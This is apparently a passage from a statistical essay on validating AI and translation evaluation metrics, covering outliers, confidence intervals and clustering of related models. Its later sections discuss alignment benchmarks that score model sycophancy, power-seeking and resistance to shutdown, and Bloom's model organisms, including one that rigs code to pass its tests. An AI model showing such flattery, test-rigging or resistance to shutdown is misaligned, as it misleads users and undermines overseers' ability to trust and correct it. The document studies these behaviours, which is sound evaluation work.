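In English–German, BLEU looked nearly as good as the neural metrics until the two outliers were removed. (This is the standard version of BLEU; another version in the appendix fell from 0.92 to 0.42.) Some of the fall in correlation is ordinary range restriction. If removing the two systems had cut the spread of human scores to 35% of its original size and changed nothing else, the range formula would take BLEU from 0.97 to 0.81 and put TER, chrF, ESIM and YiSi-1 within 0.03 of their figures in the table. The 35% was chosen to fit, but the same value fits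 all five metrics. It does not fit YiSi-2, which the formula predicts would fall only to about 0.63. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came almost entirely from the two bad systems, and its scores for the other 20 had no relation to human judgement.

Deleting outliers can also raise a correlation. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and deleting it raises BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a very poor system, and deleting that system raises the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. A paper that reported only the second figure would hide this serious error. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating Pearson's correlation, but warn against reporting only the result without them. The safest course is to report both correlations and name the deleted systems.

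Whether an outlier belongs in the validation also depends on what the metric is for. A metric meant to catch terrible models has to be validated on a sample that includes them. For this reason, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a test set with translations covering a wider range of quality than WMT's entries. The metric's ability to catch bad output also has to be tested separately. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested whether metrics could find translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For English–Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 86%. The best automatic rater reached 74%, and four others managed 8% or less, even with a cut-off chosen to suit each one.

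### The best four systems

The 2019 organisers had checked this differently, by ranking the systems by human score and recalculating the correlation for the top N, reducing N from all the systems to four. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below it. This suggested that metrics stop working on strong systems, which would be a problem for anyone trying to improve one.

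Restricting the comparison to the top N systems lowers the correlation, because the remaining systems are closer in quality, and makes it more erratic, because there are fewer of them. With only four systems, the second effect is very large. If a metric is unrelated to human scores and both are normally distributed, the correlation across four systems is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so one time in ten it will be above 0.9 or below −0.9.

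Mathur and colleagues used a rolling window to hold the number of systems fixed. They started with the four worst systems, dropped the worst, added the next one up, and continued to the top. If metrics were less reliable for strong systems, the correlation should have declined as the window moved up. In German–English, the correlation of BLEU and chrF with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked 2 to 5 and −1 for those ranked 1 to 4. Those two windows share three systems, which must have been so close together that the fourth determined the correlation. YiSi-2 reached a perfect correlation in some English–German windows, although it had no relation to human scores once the outliers were removed. Correlations were steadier in windows of eight, but there was no consistent trend with quality in any language pair.

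The top-N results did not fit the view that metrics get worse as systems improve very well either. Among the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human quality, the correlation fell in two as N shrank, stayed level in one and rose in the other. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the low correlations among the top four systems could be noise, and that 10 to 15 systems were too few to settle the question. For individual translations, *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) had found the reverse pattern, with metrics doing poorly on low-quality output.

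Rolling windows all contain the same number of systems, but the spread of those systems can vary. A window that includes an outlier covers a far wider range than its neighbours, and this alone will usually give it a higher correlation. The windows also overlap, so a smooth-looking curve contains less evidence than it seems to. For example, sixteen systems make 13 windows of four, but at most four of those windows have no systems in common. A plot of the correlations should also show each window's spread on the criterion.

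A validation study can also check whether the human scores used as the criterion are precise enough to separate the finalists. If the top four scores differ by less than their error, their order is partly luck, and even a perfect metric would fail to reproduce it. More human ratings would reduce that error.

### Agreement between benchmarks

People who build benchmarks for language models often validate them by showing that they rank models much as an established benchmark does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues studied this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), using more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They found that the measured agreement between benchmarks can depend largely on which models are compared. Kendall's correlation between Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending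 on how many models they included.

Perlitz and colleagues separated the effect of how closely models are ranked from the effect of how many are compared. For each sample size from 5 to 20, they compared randomly chosen models with models adjacent in the ranking, such as those in places 3 to 7. Benchmarks agreed less on the adjacent models at the same sample size, and the gap was widest for small sets. The adjacent sets came from anywhere in the ranking, so this result reflects how close the models are, regardless of how good they are. A separate analysis found that agreement also declines towards the top of the ranking. They report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

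They recommend using at least ten models, sampling them randomly from the full range, and reporting agreement at several levels of detail, for example among sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Better model selection alone reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. It fell to 0.10 when they also compared against an average of several benchmarks and judged agreement by what other benchmarks achieve instead of by a fixed threshold.

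These reductions show that different teams following the advice would get similar answers, but those answers may not be the ones a particular reader needs. Random samples from the full range of models all have a similarly wide spread, so they give similarly high correlations. In the earlier table, a metric with a true correlation of 0.80 across all models had a correlation of only 0.53 among the top fifth. Sampling more models at random from the full range gives a better estimate of the 0.80, but someone choosing among the strongest models needs the 0.53.

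Reporting several levels of detail addresses the problem unless the team follows the suggestion to average across groups. An average over every set of five neighbours mostly describes models in the middle and at the bottom. Readers who care about the top models need that group's figure on its own, even if it is noisy. Judging agreement relative to other benchmarks does not help much. A benchmark passes if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 84% would pass if agreement were normally distributed. The same wide range of models also raises every benchmark's agreement.

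Comparisons still often include models of widely differing ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it follows, where some pairs share as few as five models. It warns that the range of models substantially affects the correlation. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves far more room for benchmarks to rank them differently.

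*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates 15 benchmarks partly by how well each agrees with others in its field, counting a Kendall correlation above 0.7 as high. It uses 11 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It also reports each model's average score in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding, so readers can check how much the wide range of models contributes to the agreement. The table gives Kendall's correlation between these averages for all 11 models and for the five with the highest overall scores.

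| Fields compared | All 11 models | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning and knowledge | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics and general reasoning | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The Kendall coefficient of 0.82 comes from 55 pairs of models. Thirty of these pair a top-five model with one from the bottom six, and all 30 have the same order in both fields. Among the top five, six pairs have the same order in both fields and four do not. These five models' general reasoning scores lie within 3.4 percentage points of each other, and with so few models, one reversed pair changes their coefficient by 0.2. The top-five results are therefore too noisy to show that strong models rank differently in the two fields. The 0.82 is not good evidence that they rank alike either, because more than half of the pairs behind it are easy comparisons between the top five and the bottom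 six.

### Counting pairs

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the criterion. When there are no ties, adding one to Kendall's coefficient and dividing by two gives the pairwise accuracy. A Kendall coefficient of 0.82 therefore means that 91% of pairs agree, and a coefficient of 0.20 means that 60% do. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

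Measuring accuracy over pairs of systems limits the effect of outliers. The 22 English–German systems make 231 pairs, and 41 of them involve at least one of the two outliers. A metric that got all 41 right and ordered the rest at random would have an accuracy of about 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In a similar situation, YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92. However, pairwise accuracy does not protect against a wide range of quality across the systems as a whole, as the easy comparisons in *Benchmark²* illustrate. It has to be broken down by how far apart the two systems in each pair are.

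Mathur and colleagues tested whether metrics can separate close competitors by comparing significant differences in metric scores with significant differences in human scores for 1,362 pairs of translation systems. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, people still judged one system to be better in half of the pairs. When it was significant but under 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, people judged about a quarter of the pairs to be similar in quality. Most published improvements at the time were 1 or 2 points. The newer metrics made fewer errors, but more than half of any one metric's errors were shared by all the others, so agreement between metrics was weak evidence that one of two close systems was better.

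Lavie and colleagues turned the same idea into a lookup table using the 2025 WMT data. For each metric, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human judgments for any gap in metric scores. For BLEU, the probability reaches 80% at a gap of 3.0 points, but a gap of only 0.87 points is usually enough for a significant result on BLEU's own test. Between 0.87 and 3.0, a researcher can be confident that the BLEU scores differ but has little reason to think people would notice. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, has the same problem, with thresholds of 1.5 and 6.1 points on its own scale. An AI developer could build a similar table for a risk score, given enough pairs of models with measured misbehaviour.

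WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, then switched to *soft pairwise accuracy*. Pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie the same as a clear win. Soft pairwise accuracy calculates a p-value for the claim that system A beats system B, once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores. The credit for the pair is one minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If people clearly prefer A (0.02) and the metric gives A only a weak lead (0.40), the credit is 0.62. If people are almost evenly split (0.45) and the metric scores B slightly higher (0.55), the credit is 0.90, while pairwise accuracy would give zero.

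In 2025 the two measures gave very similar scores to the same metrics, but the soft version sorted them into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. A control that never saw the translations scored 0.51, so the baseline for an uninformative metric is again about a half. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* has also adopted the soft version. However, a metric gets nearly full credit on a tied pair by reporting a tie. That is fair when ranking metrics, but it means a high score does not prove that the metric can pick the better of two close systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, add that p-values do not measure the size of a difference, so the soft score is best treated as a rough measure of agreement. P-values also become more extreme as the test set grows, even if the systems stay the same.

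Lavie and colleagues also showed that the choice of systems can distort a comparison even when the range stays the same. Developers had tuned some of the 2025 translation systems to score well on particular metrics. When the organisers left out systems that might have been tuned this way, the soft accuracy of COMET-22, a popular neural metric, rose from 0.71 to 0.77. Benchmarks for language models could have the same problem if developers train models to score well on them.

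WMT (2026) showed annotators three systems' translations at once, which encourages direct comparison. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces official results for eight translation directions. WMT again uses soft pairwise accuracy to evaluate metrics on whole systems. For individual passages, it now correlates the difference in human scores between two translations of the same passage with the difference in metric scores. On whole systems, the best official entry, a modern language model, scored 0.924, and chrF, a character-matching formula from 2015, scored 0.890. On passages, they scored 0.736 and 0.601. chrF was nearly as good as the best entry at ranking systems, but much worse at comparing two translations of the same passage.

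People also find it hard to separate close competitors. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 passages, and experts then revised the scores to produce a reference ranking. On average, an annotator's preference matched the reference in only 54.7% of pairs, even though the reference was based on the annotators' own scores. Papers that report a metric's accuracy on close pairs should therefore report human accuracy as well.

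Gao and colleagues propose using metrics to reduce the number of human ratings needed, while leaving the final verdict to people. Suppose a company wants to know how much worse model A behaves than model B. An automated judge scores thousands of transcripts and rates A 3.0 points worse. People then rate 200 other transcripts and find a difference of 1.0, while the judge's scores on the same 200 give 3.2. The judge overstated the difference by 2.2 points, so subtracting 2.2 from the original 3.0 gives a corrected estimate of 0.8. The full method also weights the judge's scores by how informative they are.

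In tests on WMT data, 95% confidence intervals based on an automatic judge alone contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone. With few human ratings, though, the standard significance test gave too many false positives, and a permutation test was safer.

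Metric scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems. With plenty of machine-scored text, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the systems' human and metric score differences across passages. A correlation of 0.9 would save about 80% of the ratings, and 0.5 would save a quarter. This correlation uses only the two systems being compared, so a third, much worse system cannot inflate it.

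## How many independent data points there are

Choosing models with a realistic spread removes one source of inflation, but a correlation from a handful of models can still be far too high by chance. Chance is more likely to inflate a published correlation than to lower it, because researchers tend to publish statistically significant results. With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.50, only about one study in six will reach that threshold, and those studies will all overstate the correlation by at least 0.31. Testing several metrics makes this worse. If a team tests ten useless metrics, all unrelated to each other, on six models, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a correlation with the criterion above 0.81 or below -0.81.

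A *95% confidence interval* shows how uncertain an estimated correlation is because of chance. If many teams each tested a new random sample of models and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation.

### The Fisher interval

The chance error in a high correlation is lopsided, because a correlation of 0.90 can be far too high but cannot be more than 0.10 too low. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that stretches the scale near 1 and makes the error roughly symmetrical. For a correlation of 0.90 across six models, the calculation has four steps:

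1. Convert the correlation to Fisher's scale: z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.9/0.1) = 1.47.
2. Calculate the standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√3 = 0.58.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: 1.47 ± 1.13, or 0.34 to 2.60.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.33 to 0.99.

A correlation of 0.90 from six models could come from a nearly perfect metric or a rather weak one. A correlation of 0.80 from ten models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

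| Models | Observed 0.50 | Observed 0.80 | Observed 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the small changes to the standard error that rank correlations need. For Spearman's coefficient, the standard error is √(1 + r²/2) times as large as for Pearson's. For Kendall's, it is 0.66/√(n − 4). The five invented models in the first section gave coefficients of 0.83, 0.9 and 0.8, and all three intervals run from about −0.2 to nearly 1. Sheahan and Carroll's Spearman correlation of 0.973 across eleven models has a much narrower interval, from 0.86 to above 0.99, if the eleven models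 count as independent.

The formula also assumes that both variables are normally distributed. When a few models have extreme scores, the true uncertainty can be much larger or smaller than the formula gives.

### Resampling the models

The *bootstrap* treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, so it doesn't have to assume normality. With ten models, a computer draws ten at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the correlation, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method works for almost any statistic, including the difference between two metrics' correlations. It can also show that a result depends on one model, because about a third of the resamples leave that model out.

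With very few models the bootstrap works poorly, because no resample can contain a model that the team did not test. The five invented models have only 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough to calculate the interval for Pearson's correlation exactly. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.54 to 1, whereas Fisher's runs from −0.21 to 0.99. The bootstrap's upper limit is exactly 1 because nearly 9% of the resamples contain just two different models, with scores in the right order, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The interval would still be too narrow if the team drew 10,000 resamples or more.

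Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, used 10,000 resamples to compare metrics for image models. They trained variants of one model, and the eight variants in one experiment differed only in the size of the image crops used in training. They concluded that a matching test, in which a model finds the same part of an object in two pictures, predicts performance on detailed visual tasks better than classification accuracy does.

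In the published scores for all eight variants in that experiment, performance at tracking points through a video correlates at 0.98 with the matching test and at 0.43 with one of the two measures of classification accuracy. Without the variant that had the largest crops, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.85. The matching test still has the higher correlation, but most of its lead came from that one variant.

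### Resampling the questions

Researchers often keep the models fixed and resample the test questions. The resulting interval shows how much the correlation for these models might change with different questions. This interval is enough for a claim about these models alone, but it does not show whether a new model would fit the pattern.

Deutsch and colleagues studied how the choice of summarisation systems and the choice of documents each contribute to uncertainty about metrics that score automatic summaries. They randomly split the systems and documents in half, calculated a 95% interval for the correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They did this 1,000 times on each of three data sets. The intervals contained the other half's correlation 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents, 76% to 81% when they resampled only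 the systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. Intervals from Fisher's formula contained it 72% to 87% of the time.

They took 95% as the target and recommended resampling both the systems and the documents. That target is too high because the second half's correlation also has chance error. If the two halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By this standard, Fisher's formula and resampling only the systems both do reasonably well, while resampling both systems and documents gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three data sets. Intervals from resampling only the documents contain the second half's correlation too rarely by either standard.

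Adding test questions does not make up for having too few models. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested the effect of scoring summarization systems on every available test document instead of only those with human ratings. On two data sets, the extra documents narrowed the confidence intervals computed by resampling systems by only 1% and 6%.

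The number of systems matters much more. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one. The interval for its Kendall correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.74 in a data set of 58 systems, and from −0.09 to 0.84 in a data set of 16. Deutsch and colleagues point out that, given the wider interval, ROUGE-2 could be putting anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order.

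### How many models are enough

*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) describes an online questionnaire in which the correlation between two scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after all 274. The correlation did not stay within 0.1 of its final value until 161 people had taken part.

Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated 100,000 samples for each of seven true correlations, adding one participant at a time. For each sample they recorded the *point of stability*, the sample size after which the running correlation stayed within a chosen band around the true value. With a true correlation of 0.2 and a band of 0.1 on either side, 80% of the samples stabilised by 238 participants. Since the average published effect in personality and social psychology is about 0.21, they advised that samples should typically approach 250.

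That advice depends on the size of the correlation. If the true value is 0.7, the same standard requires only 65 participants. The advice also depends on the scale used to set the band. The authors meant to use Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their code left the band on the ordinary one. On Fisher's scale, about 260 participants are needed whatever the true correlation, because the standard error there depends only on the sample size. The authors now argue that the ordinary scale is better anyway, so they stand by their original table. The corrected code, nicebread's *corEvol* on GitHub, provides both versions.

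The simulations start at 20 participants, already more than many validations of AI metrics have. Fisher's formula is more useful for the high correlations that these validations usually report. To keep the lower end of the 95% interval within 0.1 of the observed correlation, a validation needs 31 models if that correlation is 0.90, 75 if it is 0.80 and 247 if it is 0.50.

### Related models

All of these figures are calculated as if each model were drawn independently from the target population. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and variants of one base model also share most of their weights. Checkpoints from a single training run are even more closely related. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly across the run's checkpoints, even if they have nothing to do with each other. A test of an alarm on hundreds of checkpoints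 may therefore cover only a few independent training runs.

Language models from the same family can strongly resemble each other. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) tested whether models can be identified from the integer sequences they produce, using 51 models in 17 families. When identification used four or five answers, every remaining error was between two models from the same developer.

Models from the same family also tend to make the same mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, selected test items that tricked a panel of five models from different developers. This could also penalise the panel models' relatives, so the paper rescored each family on items chosen without its panel member. Grammar scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's. The effect persisted when the family's average excluded the panel member.

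The developer's name is only a rough guide to which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights to test whether they were trained separately, and finds that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, so a validation would be wrong to count them as two families. Outsiders cannot run this test on models whose weights are secret, so they can only compare the models' behaviour.

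The *design effect* measures how much dependence between models reduces the effective sample size. For an average score, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that lies between families. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the idea to five language models voting on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The vote totals varied 3.1 times as much as independent votes would have, so the five votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This estimate is probably too low, because the calculation also counts agreement on correct answers as dependence, so five models that never made a mistake would count as one.

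A better test is whether models fail together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) applies this test to 18 models from six families. One of its measures checks whether two models pick the same wrong answer and adjusts for how tempting that answer was, since a shared mistake is weaker evidence of a connection when nearly every model makes it.

For a correlation, the number of independent data points lost depends on how strongly both variables cluster. When the metric and the criterion are unrelated, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1) times the product of their two intraclass correlations, where m is the number of models per cluster. With three models from each of four developers and both intraclass correlations at 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.64, or 2.28, so the twelve models are equivalent to about five independent ones. If the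 criterion's intraclass correlation is only 0.2 and the metric's is still 0.8, they are equivalent to about nine.

### Resampling families

A *cluster bootstrap* allows for dependence by drawing whole families instead of individual models. With eleven families, each resample takes eleven random draws, and each draw adds all the models in that family. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives another example, recordings in which each speaker contributes several samples. Ignoring the speakers makes the intervals too narrow, and resampling by speaker corrects this.

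In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) used this method on 25 image and video generators from eleven families. One test used photographs of faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down. The generators that reacted most strongly to the tampering also tended to agree best with people about how unnatural each face looked, with a correlation of 0.66. If the 25 models are treated as independent, Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.84. The published interval runs from 0.09 to 0.91, about as wide as Fisher's would be for eleven independent models, though it also covers uncertainty about the pictures and the human raters. In a second test, with altered shadows and reflections, the correlation was 0.82 and the intervals differed less: Fisher's runs from 0.63 to 0.92, and the published one from 0.54 to 0.92.

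A cluster bootstrap with only five families has the same problem as an ordinary bootstrap with five models. With so few families, leaving out one at a time and reporting every result is more informative. This shows whether the correlation depends on any one family, though it doesn't produce a confidence interval.

### Twenty-four models from nine providers

A benchmark can have many test items but a small sample of models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, power-seeking and responses to shutdown. In many scenarios, the simulated user applies more pressure when the model resists. In one, a user whose business loses $90 on every customer asks for help polishing the figures for investors, and later cites past fundraising success and a co-founder's approval. Claude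 Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

With so many scenarios, comparisons between particular models are precise. Of the 276 possible pairs, 216 differed significantly, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Claims about types of model are much less certain. Petrova and Burden report that closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, with a p-value below 0.001. (The published averages count OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B as closed.) An ordinary significance test on the 24 scores also gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the models as independent, and their scores cluster strongly by provider. The intraclass correlation is about 0.78, so for estimating an average, the 24 models provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

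Comparing the average scores of the four closed providers with those of the five open ones gives a gap of 0.51 and a p-value of about 0.065. With one provider left out at a time, the gap ranges from 0.48 (without Anthropic) to 0.80 (without Google), so no single provider is responsible for its direction. But nine providers are too few to be confident that the gap would hold for others.

### The judge study

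The accuracy of the scores depends on the judge, so Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. Averaging the 250 ratings by conversation gives 50 data points for testing how well the judge agrees with people. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores, with a Fisher interval from 0.73 to 0.91.

Extreme cases are unlikely to have inflated this correlation, because most of the conversations were borderline. The judge had scored 30 of them 3 or 4, while only 12 were clear passes and eight were clear failures. The standard deviation of the judge's scores for that mix can have been at most 1.31, which is lower than the 1.39 found across about 450 conversations in a separate comparison of judges.

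Agreement was weaker on the details. The judge and the human raters put 70% of the conversations in the same category of pass, borderline or fail. A score of 4 counted as a pass here, although it had counted as borderline during selection. The judge's F1 score for identifying which problematic behaviours had occurred was only 0.11 against the human majority.

Fifty conversations cannot show whether the judge treats all 24 models fairly. Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score the 450 conversations to check for favouritism. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated them 0.39 and 0.35 points above. This is good evidence that Claude doesn't favour its own family, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that it can't rule out a bias that all three judges share. If the judges all liked a certain style of answer, a model with that style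 would gain on all 37 behaviours.

### One factor or several

Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. Petrova and Burden summarised this pattern with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for only 7.8%. They call the first a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

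When there are fewer models than behaviours, even random numbers will produce a large first component. *Parallel analysis* measures how large by repeating the calculation on random data sets of the same size. A component's *eigenvalue* is the variance it captures, in units of one behaviour's variance. In 95% of the random data sets, the largest eigenvalue was below 5.34, or 14% of the total of 37, while the largest in the real data was 22.28, or 60%.

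This is strong evidence that the pattern is not noise, even if related models are counted as fewer independent data points. A standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue in random data is (1 + √(37/(n − 1)))², where n is the number of models. It gives 5.1 for 24 models, close to the simulated threshold, and 9.9 for nine models, still less than half of 22.28.

Petrova and Burden warn that 24 models are too few for the standard checks on sample size, that the factor structure may not be stable, and that others need to replicate it with more models. They still consider the structure robust because several indicators agree, including a very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.978). But these indicators largely repeat one another, so their agreement adds little to the parallel analysis. If 37 behaviours have an average correlation of 0.54, alpha has to be about 0.98 and the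 first component has to explain at least 55% of the variance.

The evidence for a dominant factor is also stronger than the evidence that there is only one factor. The first component explains 60.2% of the variance, and the second explains about a fifth of the rest. Parallel analysis can easily miss a smaller second factor, because it compares the second component with random data in which no dominant factor already accounts for most of the variance.

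Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative weight on the first component, and Petrova and Burden suggest that this may reflect a real tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown. But the weight was only −0.11, and the behaviour's most negative correlation with any other was −0.26. For 24 independent models, the interval around −0.26 runs from −0.60 to 0.16. A high score on this behaviour means supporting human control, so a negative weight would mean that models with better general scores did slightly worse on it, yet the paper describes them as showing less self-preservation.

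One possible cause of a general factor is that developers who work hard on honesty also work hard on everything else, and the authors accept that similar training across objectives could explain the pattern. This matters for their suggestion that future evaluations might test a few behaviours as proxies for the rest. If the factor mainly separates careful developers from careless ones, a company could not use it to judge whether making its next model more honest had also made it more willing to accept correction. Researchers could test this by subtracting each provider's average from its models' scores and checking whether the behaviours still rise and fall together. With 24 models and nine providers, that would leave the equivalent of only 15 independent observations.

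Capability is another possible cause. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, the correlation with the alignment factor was 0.72. Petrova and Burden square this correlation and conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment, leaving nearly half unexplained. The Fisher interval for the correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be from about 16% to 78%. If similarity within model families reduces the 19 models to only ten independent data points, the range widens to 3% to 86%.

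## Validating an alignment evaluation on models built to misbehave

Petrova and Burden could check their judge against people, but they didn't know the true rates of misbehaviour for their 24 models. Nobody knows these rates for ordinary models, because serious misbehaviour may occur once in many thousands of conversations and a model may hide it. Evaluators therefore often build a model organism, which is a model made to show a particular behaviour, and check whether the evaluation scores it higher than the ordinary model it came from.

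Testing an alignment evaluation on models built to misbehave is a form of *known-groups validation*, which tests whether a metric separates groups already known to differ. Medical researchers use a similar design when a condition is too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that the researchers had to recruit confirmed cases and unaffected children separately.

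A known-groups test can produce a high correlation even when the metric can't rank the models within either group. Suppose a team tests 20 ordinary models and 20 built to misbehave. Within each group, the risk score and the misbehaviour rate are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The models built to misbehave average 4 higher on both measures, so each group's average is 2 from the overall average. The gap between the groups adds 2², or 4, to the variance of each measure and to their covariance. The variation within the groups adds 1 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

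For two equal groups that are d standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation is d²/(d² + 4). A gap of 2 gives 0.50 and a gap of 6 gives 0.90. The correlation also depends on the proportion of model organisms in the sample. With a gap of 4, it would be 0.80 if half the models were organisms, but 0.14 if only one in 100 were.

### Ten quirks in Bloom

Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool for building behavioural evaluations, in December 2025. A researcher gives it a description of a behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. A language model expands the description, invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, then plays the user and any software tools in conversations with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

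In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they generally do not know how common a behaviour is in the models they test. To validate Bloom, they made ten organisms by giving Claude models system prompts (standing instructions) that each described a quirk, such as flattery, defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, or growing increasingly peppy during a conversation. For each quirk, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the organism and 50 with the same model without the prompt. They repeated this three times, and hid the quirk's instructions from the judge and the model playing the user.

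Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks, whether or not it had example transcripts. The gaps were often large. According to Anthropic's announcement, the elicitation rate for defending objects was near 0% in the ordinary model and about 70% in the organism. The corresponding rates were about 0% and 44% for deferring to users, and about 39% and 86% for rigging code to pass its tests.

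The tenth quirk was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model's rate was about 65% and the organism's about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the organism. Bloom's result was therefore probably correct, and the difference between the two groups had been assumed rather than known. The scores alone could not have settled this, because a metric that misses a real difference gives the same result as one that correctly finds none, so it took further evidence, in this case from people reading the transcripts.

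Two choices made the other nine quirks easier to separate. The team used the same description to instruct the organism and to define what Bloom should look for, so the organism matched the test almost perfectly. A behaviour that arises by accident in training comes with no such description. The team also used Claude Sonnet 4 as the ordinary model, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 when Sonnet 4 was already known to show the quirk. This is a sensible way to get a clean comparison, but it removes some cases where the two groups would have overlapped.

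The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. When GPT-5 played the user, the pep organism scored only about 1 point above the ordinary model; the gap was about 6 points with the other models in that role. The sample of ten quirks is also small. If the quirks were a random sample of behaviours, nine successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from 55% to nearly 100%.

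The experiment is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, openly displayed behaviour when a researcher can describe it accurately, but much weaker evidence that it can detect small differences between ordinary models. If two models had true elicitation rates of 10% and 20%, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 conversations per model. Bloom's published benchmark uses 300 conversations per model and behaviour, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points. However, running more conversations cannot show that the model with the higher rate in Bloom's invented scenarios also misbehaves more with real users.

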